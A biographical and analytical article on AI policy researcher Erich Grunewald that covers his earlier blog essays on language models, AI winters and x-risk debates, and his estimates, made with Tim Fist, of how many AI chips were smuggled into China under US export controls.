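# Erich Grunewald: from software engineering and blogging to AI chip policy

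## What is Erich Grunewald's professional background?

Erich Grunewald is a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that advises policymakers on advanced artificial intelligence. He works on AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and on the US export controls that restrict sales of the best ones to China. He is best known for estimating how many of these chips smugglers have brought into China. He did much of that work with Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Smugglers don't declare their shipments, so judging whether the controls work requires estimates like these. Before working on AI policy, Grunewald was a programmer and wrote a blog.

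### From programming to research

Grunewald studied at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where he took a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and a master's in interaction design. His biographies at IAPS, the legal and security publication Lawfare and the online magazine AI Frontiers all list these degrees and an earlier career in software. The three biographies are nearly identical, so they probably come from one text and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. None of them gives a year for either degree.

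The only detail about an employer in those years comes from Rethink Priorities (2022), the research organisation that hired him next. It introduced him as a programmer, "most recently for a crypto quant hedge fund", meaning one that trades cryptocurrencies using mathematical models. Rethink Priorities did not name the fund, and the later biographies do not mention it. How long he worked as a programmer is also uncertain. On a forum profile from about mid-2023, Grunewald put himself in the category "Working (6-15 years)". If that covers his whole working life, he started in 2017 or earlier and had worked for at least four or five years before he changed careers.

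The account erwald on the code-sharing site GitHub holds two small public packages, one in the programming language Elixir and one in Elm. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, links the account to Grunewald. It lists a repository under the same account name with a note by its owner, "This is the personal blog of myself, Erich Grunewald." Both packages calculate the edit distance between two lists, meaning the smallest number of changes that turns the first list into the second. For example, turning (a, b, c) into (a, c, d) takes two steps: delete b, then add d. Programmers use calculations like this to update a long list on a screen without redrawing all of it. The packages confirm that he was a programmer, but not at what level he worked.

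He changed careers in 2022. Rethink Priorities listed him among that year's new permanent staff, as a research assistant in its AI Governance & Strategy department. The month he joined is not clear from the list.

Rethink Priorities expected to hire 32 people that year, for a total of 58, and four of the recruits it listed joined its AI governance department. Ashwin Acharya had been an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Shaun Ee had coordinated cyber policy for the government of Singapore, and Amanda El-Dakhakhni had held policy and legal roles in the US Senate and the White House. Grunewald took a junior post with the lowest title of the four, and he was the only one for whom Rethink Priorities listed no earlier job in policy or research.

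By June 2023, Grunewald was one of two people in the department working on compute policy, which concerns who may obtain and use large amounts of computing power for AI. He was studying how the new US export controls had affected China's supply of AI chips, including both how many chips China could make itself and how many it could smuggle in.

His later promotions are harder to date. IAPS now lists him as a senior researcher, but Lawfare and AI Frontiers, which published an article of his in February 2026, list him as a "researcher". The senior title may be newer than that article, or the editors may have shortened it. According to AI Frontiers, he also edits The Substrate, a blog about AI hardware.

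### AI chips and the export controls

Training an AI model consists largely of simple arithmetic, repeated an enormous number of times. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, does many of these calculations at once, and the developers of the most advanced models connect thousands of chips to work on the same model. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. Conventional memory delivers about 25 gigabytes of data a second and modern HBM delivers 3.35 terabytes, more than 130 times as much, according to Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher in *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the export controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

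The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the export controls. One of its lists covers products, including chips that exceed certain technical thresholds, which sellers need a licence to ship to certain countries. Another, the Entity List, names companies that sellers need a licence to supply, and for many of them BIS starts from the presumption that it will refuse. BIS also publishes "red flags", warning signs that exporters must look into before shipping, and it expects companies to show that they took care to find out where their goods would go.

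In October 2022 BIS restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and key components of those machines. The restrictions reinforce one another, because a country that cannot buy chips will try to make them, and one that cannot buy the machines will try to build those too. The first version covered a chip only if it exceeded both a threshold for processing power and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its best products and kept selling them to China, legally, as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed test, covered chips with as little as a third of the earlier processing power, added a measure of performance per area of silicon, and extended the restrictions to 43 more countries so that buyers could not route orders through them. The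 changes of December 2024 cut off China's access to HBM from the HBM2E generation onward, covered chip-making machines that foreign factories produce with American technology, and added another 140 companies to the Entity List. CSIS ends its account there, but BIS has kept revising the rules. In November 2026 IAPS's home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, still called for additional measures against gaps in the rules and in their enforcement. One problem IAPS singles out is remote access, where a customer rents the use of advanced chips over the internet and no chip has to cross a border.

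BIS can close a loophole like the one Nvidia used by rewriting a threshold, but a stricter rule doesn't address smuggling, because smugglers are already breaking the existing one. CSIS points to investigative reports of large operations that smuggle whole servers as well as loose chips, with some single orders above $100 million. Grunewald took up the empirical question of how much smuggling occurs in total.

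### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

As far as the record shows, Grunewald came to IAPS when the department that had hired him became the think tank, not by applying from outside. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a page that reproduces text from the charity's US tax filing, dates this change to 2023 and identifies the department as AI Governance and Strategy. Rethink Priorities spent $1.5 million on the new think tank that year. In the same filing, it listed a report on AI chip smuggling into China among the year's achievements. It said that The Times had covered the report, that senior US policymakers had taken an interest, and that audiences had asked the authors for briefings. This is the charity's own account of its success, and it gives no example of a decision that the report changed. It does show that the smuggling work found readers only about a year after Grunewald started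 in the field.

IAPS has described its parent, Rethink Priorities, as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes legal and financial responsibility for a project with no charitable status of its own. Rethink Priorities' operations staff handled its administration, and IAPS answered to Rethink Priorities' board.

IAPS began with three teams, covering AI regulation, compute governance (the older name for compute policy), and international governance and China. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, its launch statement, describes the compute team's task as understanding what the existing US export controls were doing and which changes to them, or to their enforcement, would be feasible and worthwhile. This was roughly the project Grunewald already had.

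By November 2026, IAPS no longer listed its regulation team among its focus areas and had added a team on "frontier security", which covers topics such as AI-driven cyberattacks and emergency preparedness. The compute policy team remained, with a more technical programme than before. It now studies technical ways to enforce export controls, including hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features that a manufacturer builds into the chip. One example is location verification, which would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in a forbidden country. The team also works on information security and supply chain security. According to IAPS, Grunewald works on export controls and the security of AI data centres.

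The institute has grown a good deal since its launch, and most of the money on record comes from one source. In January 2024, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a first grant of $2,916,898 for salaries and running costs, followed by a second of $828,049 in April (Open Philanthropy, 2024). A third, in April 2025, was for $11,510,081 over two years (Good Ventures, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, 2025). The three grants total about $15.3 million. The third comes to roughly $5.8 million a year, nearly four times what Rethink Priorities spent on the whole programme in 2023. Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). In *2025 Year in Review* (2025), Jenny Marron, the institute's executive director, reported that IAPS had significantly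 expanded its research, its work with policymakers and its public presence.

IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations. That excludes the chip makers whose sales it wants to restrict, as well as the AI companies that compete with Chinese ones and might gain from tighter controls. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, made the grants under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and a funder with that programme is more likely than most to think that computing power needs controlling. This is a reason to check the arithmetic in the institute's papers with some care, though it is not evidence that the arithmetic is wrong.

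### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy are both part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with the money or time they have. Grunewald was part of the movement for years before he had a job in it. The topics its members work on can seem unrelated to outsiders. The Rethink Priorities staff list where Grunewald first appears also includes people working on global health, invertebrate welfare and the risks of advanced nanotechnology. Members choose topics by asking how much is at stake and whether extra effort would change anything.

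The rationalist community is a looser group of writers and readers around the internet forum LessWrong. They discuss how to reason well, how to put honest probabilities on predictions, and what might happen if people build machines smarter than themselves. The two groups overlap heavily. *Effective altruism*, a page on a personal website, recounts how its writer first heard of the movement on LessWrong, probably in 2011 or 2012, through a post about a charity evaluator.

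Many people in both groups came to believe that advanced AI could catastrophically escape human control, and some of them looked for something a government could regulate. Chips are an obvious candidate because, unlike software, which anyone can copy, they have to be physically manufactured and shipped. Only a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries can make the best AI chips or the tools used to produce them. Worrying about AI on a philosophy-minded forum can therefore lead naturally to studying customs data.

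Grunewald was a regular on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and his profile showed 228 comments by about mid-2023. He told readers there that he worked for Rethink Priorities but wrote "purely on my own behalf". In a later comment, he called the forum "(fairly) dead" and said he no longer read it much, which made him "somewhat sad".

Grunewald's interest in effective altruism predates his work at Rethink Priorities. Ecosyste.ms dates the code repository for his blog to 3 December 2020, before he joined the organization. Five months later, in *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, Grunewald (2021) asked Korsgaard, a Kantian moral philosopher, why utilitarians seemed to have such an outsize influence on the world. His examples were Peter Singer, Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, whom he credited with helping to found effective altruism. He published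 the interview on his blog and posted an excerpt to the forum.

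## What did Grunewald's blog and forum posts argue?

Grunewald published essays on a personal blog and reposted many of them to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers argued with him in the comments. His early posts had little to do with AI. He reviewed the research on whether vegan diets are healthy and whether QWERTY is a bad keyboard layout, wrote about Kant and game theory, and interviewed Korsgaard and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. His forum profile also lists posts on the risk of famine in Somalia and on how many billionaires effective altruism would have in five years. By 2023 he had turned to AI.

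### Early posts on ethics and evidence

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Korsgaard, a Kantian, told Grunewald that it makes no sense to add up goods across different creatures, because whatever is good must be good for some particular creature. In her example, Jack would enjoy Jill's convertible more than Jill does, so a utilitarian should take it from her and give it to him. Korsgaard thought this would be better for Jack and worse for Jill, but no better overall.

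She could still see why utilitarians had so much influence. She told Grunewald that the idea of doing a lot of good is appealing, and that utilitarianism is easier to understand than Kant's theory, at least on the surface. But she called charity a "band-aid" for global poverty, which in her view needs a political solution.

Grunewald defended Korsgaard's views in the comments. She ties an animal's moral standing partly to its pursuing what is good for it, and a reader, MichaelStJules, asked about a being that can suffer but can't do anything about it. Grunewald quoted a passage from her book *Fellow Creatures* but admitted that it didn't counter the objection. He then gave a better reply of hers, that standing depends on the kind of creature, so an infant counts as a human being at an early stage of life. MichaelStJules asked why someone whose genes never allow for reasoning wouldn't be a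 different kind of creature, and Grunewald didn't answer that question. He also suggested that Kantian duties to help others might lead to something like effective altruism, but said he hadn't read much of the literature.

In *How Bad Is QWERTY Really*, Grunewald looked at both the research on the keyboard and people's reasons for doing it. Economists wrote much of the research, because QWERTY may be a case of path dependence, where a market stays with an inferior product because of an early accident. Grunewald thought many of them were really arguing about whether markets are efficient, and that readers should bear this in mind. He expected the layout to have some real flaws, because he thought its designers were unlikely to have got it nearly right after a few tries.

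### Are language models "just" pattern matchers?

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next token, roughly the next word, in an enormous amount of text. Critics such as Gary Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender concluded that LLMs only match patterns or stitch together phrases from their training data. In *Against LLM Reductionism*, posted in March 2023, Grunewald granted that these descriptions were partly true. But he objected to what people infer from them: that LLMs only memorise, fail on anything unlike their training data, and contain no model of the world.

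His evidence came from other people's experiments. Lewkowycz and colleagues had trained a Google model further on technical writing, and it then solved about half of a set of hard mathematics problems. To check whether it had memorised answers, they searched the training data for the 100 problems it did best on, changed the wording and numbers of problems, and compared its solutions with the official ones. They found no sign of memorisation in any of these checks.

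Nanda and colleagues went further and worked out what a model had learned. They trained a tiny network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 comes to 2), though their clock had 113 hours. The network soon got nearly every training example right but still failed on sums it hadn't seen. Much later, its errors on the new sums suddenly dropped to almost nothing. They found that it had stopped relying on memorised answers and was converting the numbers into rotations around a circle, a method that works for every sum. Grunewald attributed the change to the training procedure, which penalised large values inside the network. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger values than storing one rule.

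He cited Li and colleagues as evidence that language models can form models of the world. They trained a language model on records of Othello games and found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered that representation mid-game, the model's predicted moves changed to match, so the model was using it.

The addition and Othello experiments are strong evidence about small networks, each trained on one narrow task. Grunewald conceded that there was less evidence for general algorithms inside LLMs. He also described how he had mistakenly taken one experiment, in which researchers edited an LLM so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, as nearly conclusive evidence that LLMs use something like human concepts. He then read that the edit failed when a prompt didn't mention the tower by name.

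In the rest of his argument, Grunewald distinguished how a system was trained from what it does. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people want friendship and prestige, and they use contraceptives. He imagined 100,000 isolated chimpanzees guessing the next word in internet texts, with only the best 1% allowed to breed. After a trillion years, he thought, the chimpanzees might well know a lot about humans and be able to reason, because both would help them guess. He left open whether LLMs could ever reach general intelligence in this way.

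The best objection came from a commenter on LessWrong, who thought that any such abilities arise in spite of the training objective. LLMs had been trained on vast amounts of computer code but still couldn't reliably multiply four-digit numbers, and the commenter argued that this was because predicting the next token gives them "zero incentive" to learn the method. There is some incentive, since a model that can multiply will be better at predicting the answer to a multiplication. But it may well be tiny, and Grunewald had made a similar point in a footnote, where he wrote that addition is a very small part of an LLM's training data and that the rules for it compete for space with everything else. LLMs have since become far better at mathematics, but developers now also train them in other ways, so the improvement doesn't settle whether prediction alone would have been enough.

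Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against LLM Reductionism* raised other problems. One reader, titotal, noted that people were impressed when ChatGPT solved the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, although the internet is full of worked solutions. Titotal thought a version with transparent doors was a better test, and ChatGPT got that one wrong. Grunewald agreed that people might be overestimating current models. In 2025 Daniel Smith found a flaw in the chimpanzee story. Grunewald had listed both the ability and the motivation to gain knowledge among the experiment's likely results, but the chimpanzees inherit what they know, so nothing in the experiment selects for curiosity or for learning during a lifetime.

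### The chance of an AI winter

Grunewald posted *The Prospect of an AI Winter* later the same month. An AI winter is a period in which interest in AI and funding for it collapse. There have been two so far, usually dated 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, and Grunewald blamed both mainly on researchers' failure to deliver what they had promised. William Eden had argued on Twitter that another was coming, because AI systems were too unreliable, wouldn't improve much as hardware progress ran out, and wouldn't make enough money. Grunewald put the probability of another winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global investment in AI.

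On reliability, he argued that people judge AI by the newest things it can do, which it does badly, and forget the older tasks it has mastered. Two years earlier, a writer known as janus had asked GPT-3 to sort lists of ten single-digit numbers. With 32 worked examples in the prompt, it got none of 50 right. Grunewald gave ChatGPT five such lists and it sorted them all, a large difference, though the test was very small. He accepted that driving was harder, because a car has to manage every part of the task safely, and thought this made an AI winter slightly more likely.

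He addressed hardware with a rough model of when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He assumed that this would take 10^35 arithmetic operations, about a hundred billion times as many as the largest models of the day had used. He also assumed that chips' performance per dollar would double every 1.5 to 3.1 years until 2030, and more slowly after that. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every 6 to 38 months or so, and spending on a single training run would double every 6 to 10 months until it reached $10 billion. The model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2045.

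The result depends heavily on the 10^35 figure. When Grunewald instead used a range of 10^28 to 10^33 from a forecasting site, the median date moved to 2029, which he called "terrifying". Matthew Barnett, a reader, warned against extrapolating the trend in algorithms, because the data came only from image recognition and nobody understood well what drove the trend.

Eden's argument about money relied partly on an estimate that a ChatGPT answer cost three to five times as much as a web search. Grunewald replied that improvements in chips alone would close that gap in three to six years, and he expected ChatGPT and similar products to be profitable within one or two years if they weren't already. He cited an estimate that ChatGPT's hardware cost $700,000 a day to run, or about $1.60 a month per user, compared with a subscription price of $20. But most users paid nothing, and at that rate the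 hardware would cost about $255 million a year, more than the $200 million in revenue that OpenAI reportedly expected for 2023.

Several readers objected to the definition of a winter. titotal pointed out that the dot-com crash would probably have met it, although internet use kept growing afterward. titotal put the chance of such a fall in AI investment above 30% and thought an "AI autumn" more likely than a winter, with steady funding and slower progress. Grunewald replied that he had chosen a loose definition to be charitable to Eden. He argued that if a fall of half was unlikely, a real winter was even less likely.

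The logic is sound, but it only helps if 5% is right for the loose definition, and that estimate looks low for a period of almost seven years. Grunewald reports in a footnote that corporate investment in AI fell by 49% from 2014 to 2015, and that private investment in cryptocurrency companies fell by 48% from 2018 to 2019. So funding can nearly halve in a year without anything most people would call a winter.

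The fall had not come by December 2026. In November, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That fits Grunewald's forecast, but the forecast has years left to run, and a 5% forecast would usually look right at this stage even if the true chance were 20%. The prediction about profit is harder to score. The Bank still thought share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected, but that doesn't show whether ChatGPT itself covers its costs.

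Grunewald was probably too cautious about the cost of running models, since he assumed that only the chips would improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate the computing needed halves in less than five months, which is faster than the fastest rate in Grunewald's model. The estimate makes three to six years look slow, though it doesn't measure what a chatbot's answer costs.

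### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Grunewald had said in the winter post that an AI winter would relieve him, because humanity was completely unprepared for transformative AI. That worry became much more public in spring 2023, when prominent researchers and company leaders warned of existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI destroys humanity or its long-term prospects. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini answered that these warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, including biased algorithms. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) complained that almost nobody on either side had offered evidence, and he looked for some.

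He began with policy, noting that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which it might have ignored if x-risk had crowded them out. He counted the British government's AI Safety Summit against his view, since three of its four roundtables on risks concerned x-risk. But he gave it less weight because an international summit will naturally concentrate on global dangers.

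He also compared Google searches for x-risk with searches for 14 topics, people and organisations associated with present harms. Using a statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI, he concluded that x-risk had not reduced interest in present harms, with copyright as a possible exception. His table is a little less favourable, because interest in x-risk also went with less interest in "AI ethics", which he didn't mention as an exception. For ten of the 14, the estimate can't be distinguished from zero. The other two, Bender and Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, drew more interest when interest in x-risk was higher. All these effects are modest, and Grunewald admitted that the model probably left out factors that influence both kinds of search.

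Critics of x-risk had gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before, and their organisations were still raising money. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. Grunewald noted that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so the 2023 grant rules out only a quick collapse in funding. He learned little from his comparison with environmentalism, where few people who care about present damage dismiss future damage.

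The replies were mostly friendly, and the main disagreement was about what motivates the critics. RyanCarey thought some of the loudest critics saw AI as an instrument of oppression and opposed the concern about x-risk because x-risk "could kill everyone equally". Another reader, freedomandutility, doubted this because the same people would favour action against extreme climate change and nuclear war. Ryan Greenblatt disputed a side point, that x-risk means everyone dies, because an AI takeover might leave people alive.

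Later evidence supports Grunewald on public opinion. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, reports an experiment with 10,800 participants in which Emma Hoes found that people kept putting present threats first. This is better evidence than search data, but it covers only what people worry about, not where legislators' time or donors' money goes. *AI and the falling sky*, an academic paper, still argues that existential risk diverts attention, and points to conflicts of interest among technology leaders who lead the public debate on AI ethics.

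Grunewald came to think that the dispute over distraction didn't matter much, because people disagree about it only when they disagree about how large the risks are, so he wanted them to argue about the risks. He was concerned that if millions or billions of AI agents could do nearly everything a person working from home can do, many of them would work on building better AI, and humans would soon stop being the most capable species. He didn't think this alone meant doom, but he thought people should take the possibility seriously. He added that nobody needs to be a utilitarian to value human survival.

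### The writing and the change of career

Grunewald doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he left programming for AI policy. Rethink Priorities hired him in 2022, and all three of these AI posts came out in 2023, so the job may have led to the posts rather than the reverse. His earlier writing could have helped him get the job, but neither he nor Rethink Priorities has said so.

The links on record are looser. His employer belonged to the movement on whose forum he had been posting since at least 2021, and where he discussed export controls as well as philosophy. He was also already estimating things that nobody had measured. In a footnote to the winter post, he asked whether OpenAI could pay people to write more training data. He multiplied ranges for wages, working hours and typing speed, and found that $200,000 a month would buy about 173 million words a year, with a 90% interval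 of 94 to 321 million. At that rate, doubling the data behind one leading model would take some 6,000 years.

Grunewald commented in the winter post on how his job might affect his views. He said he worked on AI governance and would "pretty much be out of a job" if a winter came, but he thought he would have held the same opinion if he had still been a programmer.

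## What did Grunewald and Tim Fist find about chip smuggling?

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They published the estimate in June 2025, after about two years of work on the subject. Nobody has a count to check it against, so its reliability depends on their method.

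Fist also came to policy from engineering, with degrees in aerospace engineering and political science from Monash University and five years of work on AI chips and software. Fist was a fellow at CNAS when the two began writing together, and by 2025 was director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS.

### The 2023 forecasts

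Grunewald wrote the first long report on the subject, *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023), with Michael Aird, then acting co-director of IAPS. They thought only a few hundred controlled chips would reach China in 2023. They wanted to know how many could get through in 2025 if people linked to the Chinese state made a serious effort and the US did nothing new to stop them.

Grunewald and Aird described two routes. Smugglers could set up many shell companies, which do no real business, and place small orders with distributors in third countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Or they could run a few real cloud companies, which rent out computing power, buy in bulk from Nvidia or from server makers, and send a large share of the chips on to China. Grunewald and Aird estimated 1,500 chips for the shell companies and 14,000 for the cloud companies. Their overall estimate was 5,500,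 partly because they suspected that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. The 95% interval ran from 150 to 200,000.

Three weeks later, Fist and Grunewald published CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), with Fist as lead author. It considered the same two routes and found that a concerted effort could bring in from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. Fist and Grunewald later summarised this as a 50% chance that such an effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. That is over twice the IAPS figure, which was for a later year, but the ranges are so wide that the difference doesn't mean much.

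Both papers recommended that Congress give BIS roughly $50 million more a year, and that BIS keep a registry of who owns controlled chips abroad. Grunewald and Aird also wanted more study of four other measures: stricter checks on buyers, licences for exports to key third countries, an interagency programme to secure the supply chain, and end-user checks by governments in Southeast Asia. BIS extended its restrictions to more countries two weeks after their report, too soon for the report to have been the cause.

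In the CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist also proposed random inspections and calculated how many BIS would need. Suppose the registry lists 1 million chips and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them. A chip picked at random has a 99% chance of being where it should be, and the chance that *n* inspections all find their chip is 0.99ⁿ. This drops to 10% when *n* = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 229. So if BIS checked 229 chips and found them all, it could be 90% confident that smugglers had taken fewer than 10,000. Two rounds a year would take about 460 inspections. To save money, owners could mail the chosen chips to a US commercial office at short notice. Grunewald and Fist estimated that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year. The method works only if the registry is complete, because BIS can't select unregistered chips for inspection.

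CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) proposed the registry and the inspections directly to BIS. It also acknowledged that shipments of only tens or hundreds of chips are very difficult to stop at the border. That many may be enough to train a specialised model for writing code or predicting protein sequences, though a leading general-purpose model takes thousands.

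### The evidence for large-scale smuggling

In 2024, reporters began to uncover much bigger deals. Grunewald and Fist drew on this reporting and three other kinds of evidence in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

There was a precedent for smuggling AI chips. Shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. This shows that some middlemen are willing to break US rules, but it is weak evidence of how many AI chips they could get.

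Grunewald and Fist also pointed to the incentive to smuggle. The best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training AI as the best one Nvidia could legally sell to China, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese chip. They added that only two of 22 notable models from China were trained on Chinese chips. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia could still legally sell the A800 and H800 to China until October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s.

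The press reports are better evidence because they describe actual deals. The Information, drawing on interviews and procurement documents, reported that a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At eight chips to a server, that is enough for 300 servers. A broker in Malaysia helped the company set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented data centre space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later. The order was worth more than twice the $55 million that BIS spent on all its export enforcement in 2024.

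*Diversion and resale* (2026), a later study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists a deal in which 4,800 chips that cost $180 million sold for $230 million, a margin of about $10,000 a chip.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one site, Baidu Tieba, stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. If all 132 listings were like these, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and thought some listings were fake or for counterfeit goods. Several sellers may also have been offering the same chips. But Grunewald and Fist expected the largest deals never to appear online. They treated the listings mainly as proof that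 a market existed.

### How the simulation works

They estimated the total with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer many times over picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result, producing a spread of possible totals. The paper's first appendix lists the inputs, which cover the same two routes as in 2023.

Grunewald and Fist estimated smuggling through shell companies by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips in July 2024, and their own search found a similar number. They assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, and that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average. If doubling and halving are equally likely, the middle of these ranges is about 75 sellers with 130 chips a month each, or nearly 120,000 chips a year.

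For the other route, they assumed that between one and ten cloud companies served as fronts, that each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, and that 40% to 99% of those chips went to China. They set the upper limit at 100,000 because larger orders tend to make the news.

They estimated a 75% chance that shell companies were the only route smugglers used on a large scale, and a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes. They assigned the remaining 5% to the whole framework being wrong, and represented that case with random noise. The median of about 140,000 chips therefore comes mostly from the shell-company route.

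They then compared the smuggled chips with the others China acquired in 2024, mainly Huawei's Ascend chips and about a million of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that was still legal to sell there. Smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the new capacity for training models (median 10%) and 1% to 30% of the new capacity for running them (median 6%). The second share is lower because the H20 is relatively good at running models. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* attributes to Grunewald a higher estimate of one-tenth to one-half of China's training capacity.

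### Problems with the estimate

The result depends heavily on how many chips each seller sells. In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, sellers averaged about 200 chips a year. Seventy sellers at that rate would sell 14,000 chips, a tenth of the published median. But the simulation uses 200 a year as the bottom of the range, and the midpoint of the range is closer to 1,600.

Grunewald and Fist used a higher average per seller because reporters had documented single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few sellers of that size would raise the total a lot. They also thought some large, professional operations had escaped notice. But they acknowledged that reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, which would mean the typical seller is smaller than the reports suggest. An average above 200 is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that the average was eight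 times as high. The method can also count a chip twice if one seller supplies another.

Parts of the paper make stronger claims than the simulation supports. Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, though their range starts at 10,000. Epoch AI gives the simulation's 90% interval as 17,000 to 772,000. If the spread is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), there is about a 40% chance that the total was below 100,000. Elsewhere, Grunewald and Fist write that the total was "more likely than not" over 100,000, which fits the simulation better.

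In an article for the AI Policy Bulletin, *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, Grunewald called for the US to "strengthen, not weaken" its controls, starting by eliminating smuggling. The title overstates the case if it means that China usually gets its computing power through smuggling, since the median estimate is that smuggled chips account for a tenth of its new training capacity.

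Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track, Quartz reported. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary of commerce, told Congress that diversion was "a fact". Huang's argument about weight doesn't apply to single cards, which 75 of the 132 listings offered. Nvidia has said that illicit trade would burden its business. Grunewald and Fist replied that exporters still have little reason to find out where their chips end up, because they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations.

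### Later cases and estimates

The largest case so far became public in 2026. The US Department of Justice charged several employees of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of the servers in China, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that most of them went there. The charges are still allegations. Grunewald and Fist had singled out Super Micro in their paper because its servers appeared repeatedly in reports about smuggling.

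Another case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 or so went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

In both cases a single company bought chips in bulk, which looks more like the cloud route than like dozens of small sellers. The two cases account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Grunewald and Fist had estimated only a 20% chance that the cloud route was used on a large scale in 2024. They may have been about right on the total but wrong about the route, or smugglers may have changed their methods in 2025.

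Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of 66,000 to 440,000, and 280,000 in 2025. The 2024 figure is close to Grunewald and Fist's but isn't independent of it. Part of Epoch AI's method multiplies the number of sellers by their sales, using Grunewald and Fist's ranges for 2024, and both gave feedback on the study. The newsletter ChinaTalk also starts its estimate from their 2024 figure.

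The rest of Epoch AI's method is more independent. Epoch AI adds up the chips in indictments and news reports and assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light. Its estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is the equivalent of 530,000 H100s, compared with 700,000 from the method based on sellers. The rough agreement is some support for Grunewald and Fist, but the assumption about detection is close to a guess, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

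The 2023 forecasts now look much too low. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is above 200,000 chips, the top of Grunewald and Aird's 95% interval. C4ADS (2026), a research group, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through universities and via Southeast Asia.

### What became of the recommendations

The first of Grunewald and Fist's six recommendations in 2025 was for Nvidia and its distributors to check their buyers more thoroughly. Nvidia has an estimated 80% to 95% of the market, so it could demand the same of the companies it supplies. It is unclear how far the industry has followed this advice. The Super Micro case shows that a company's checks do little good if its own staff are helping the smugglers.

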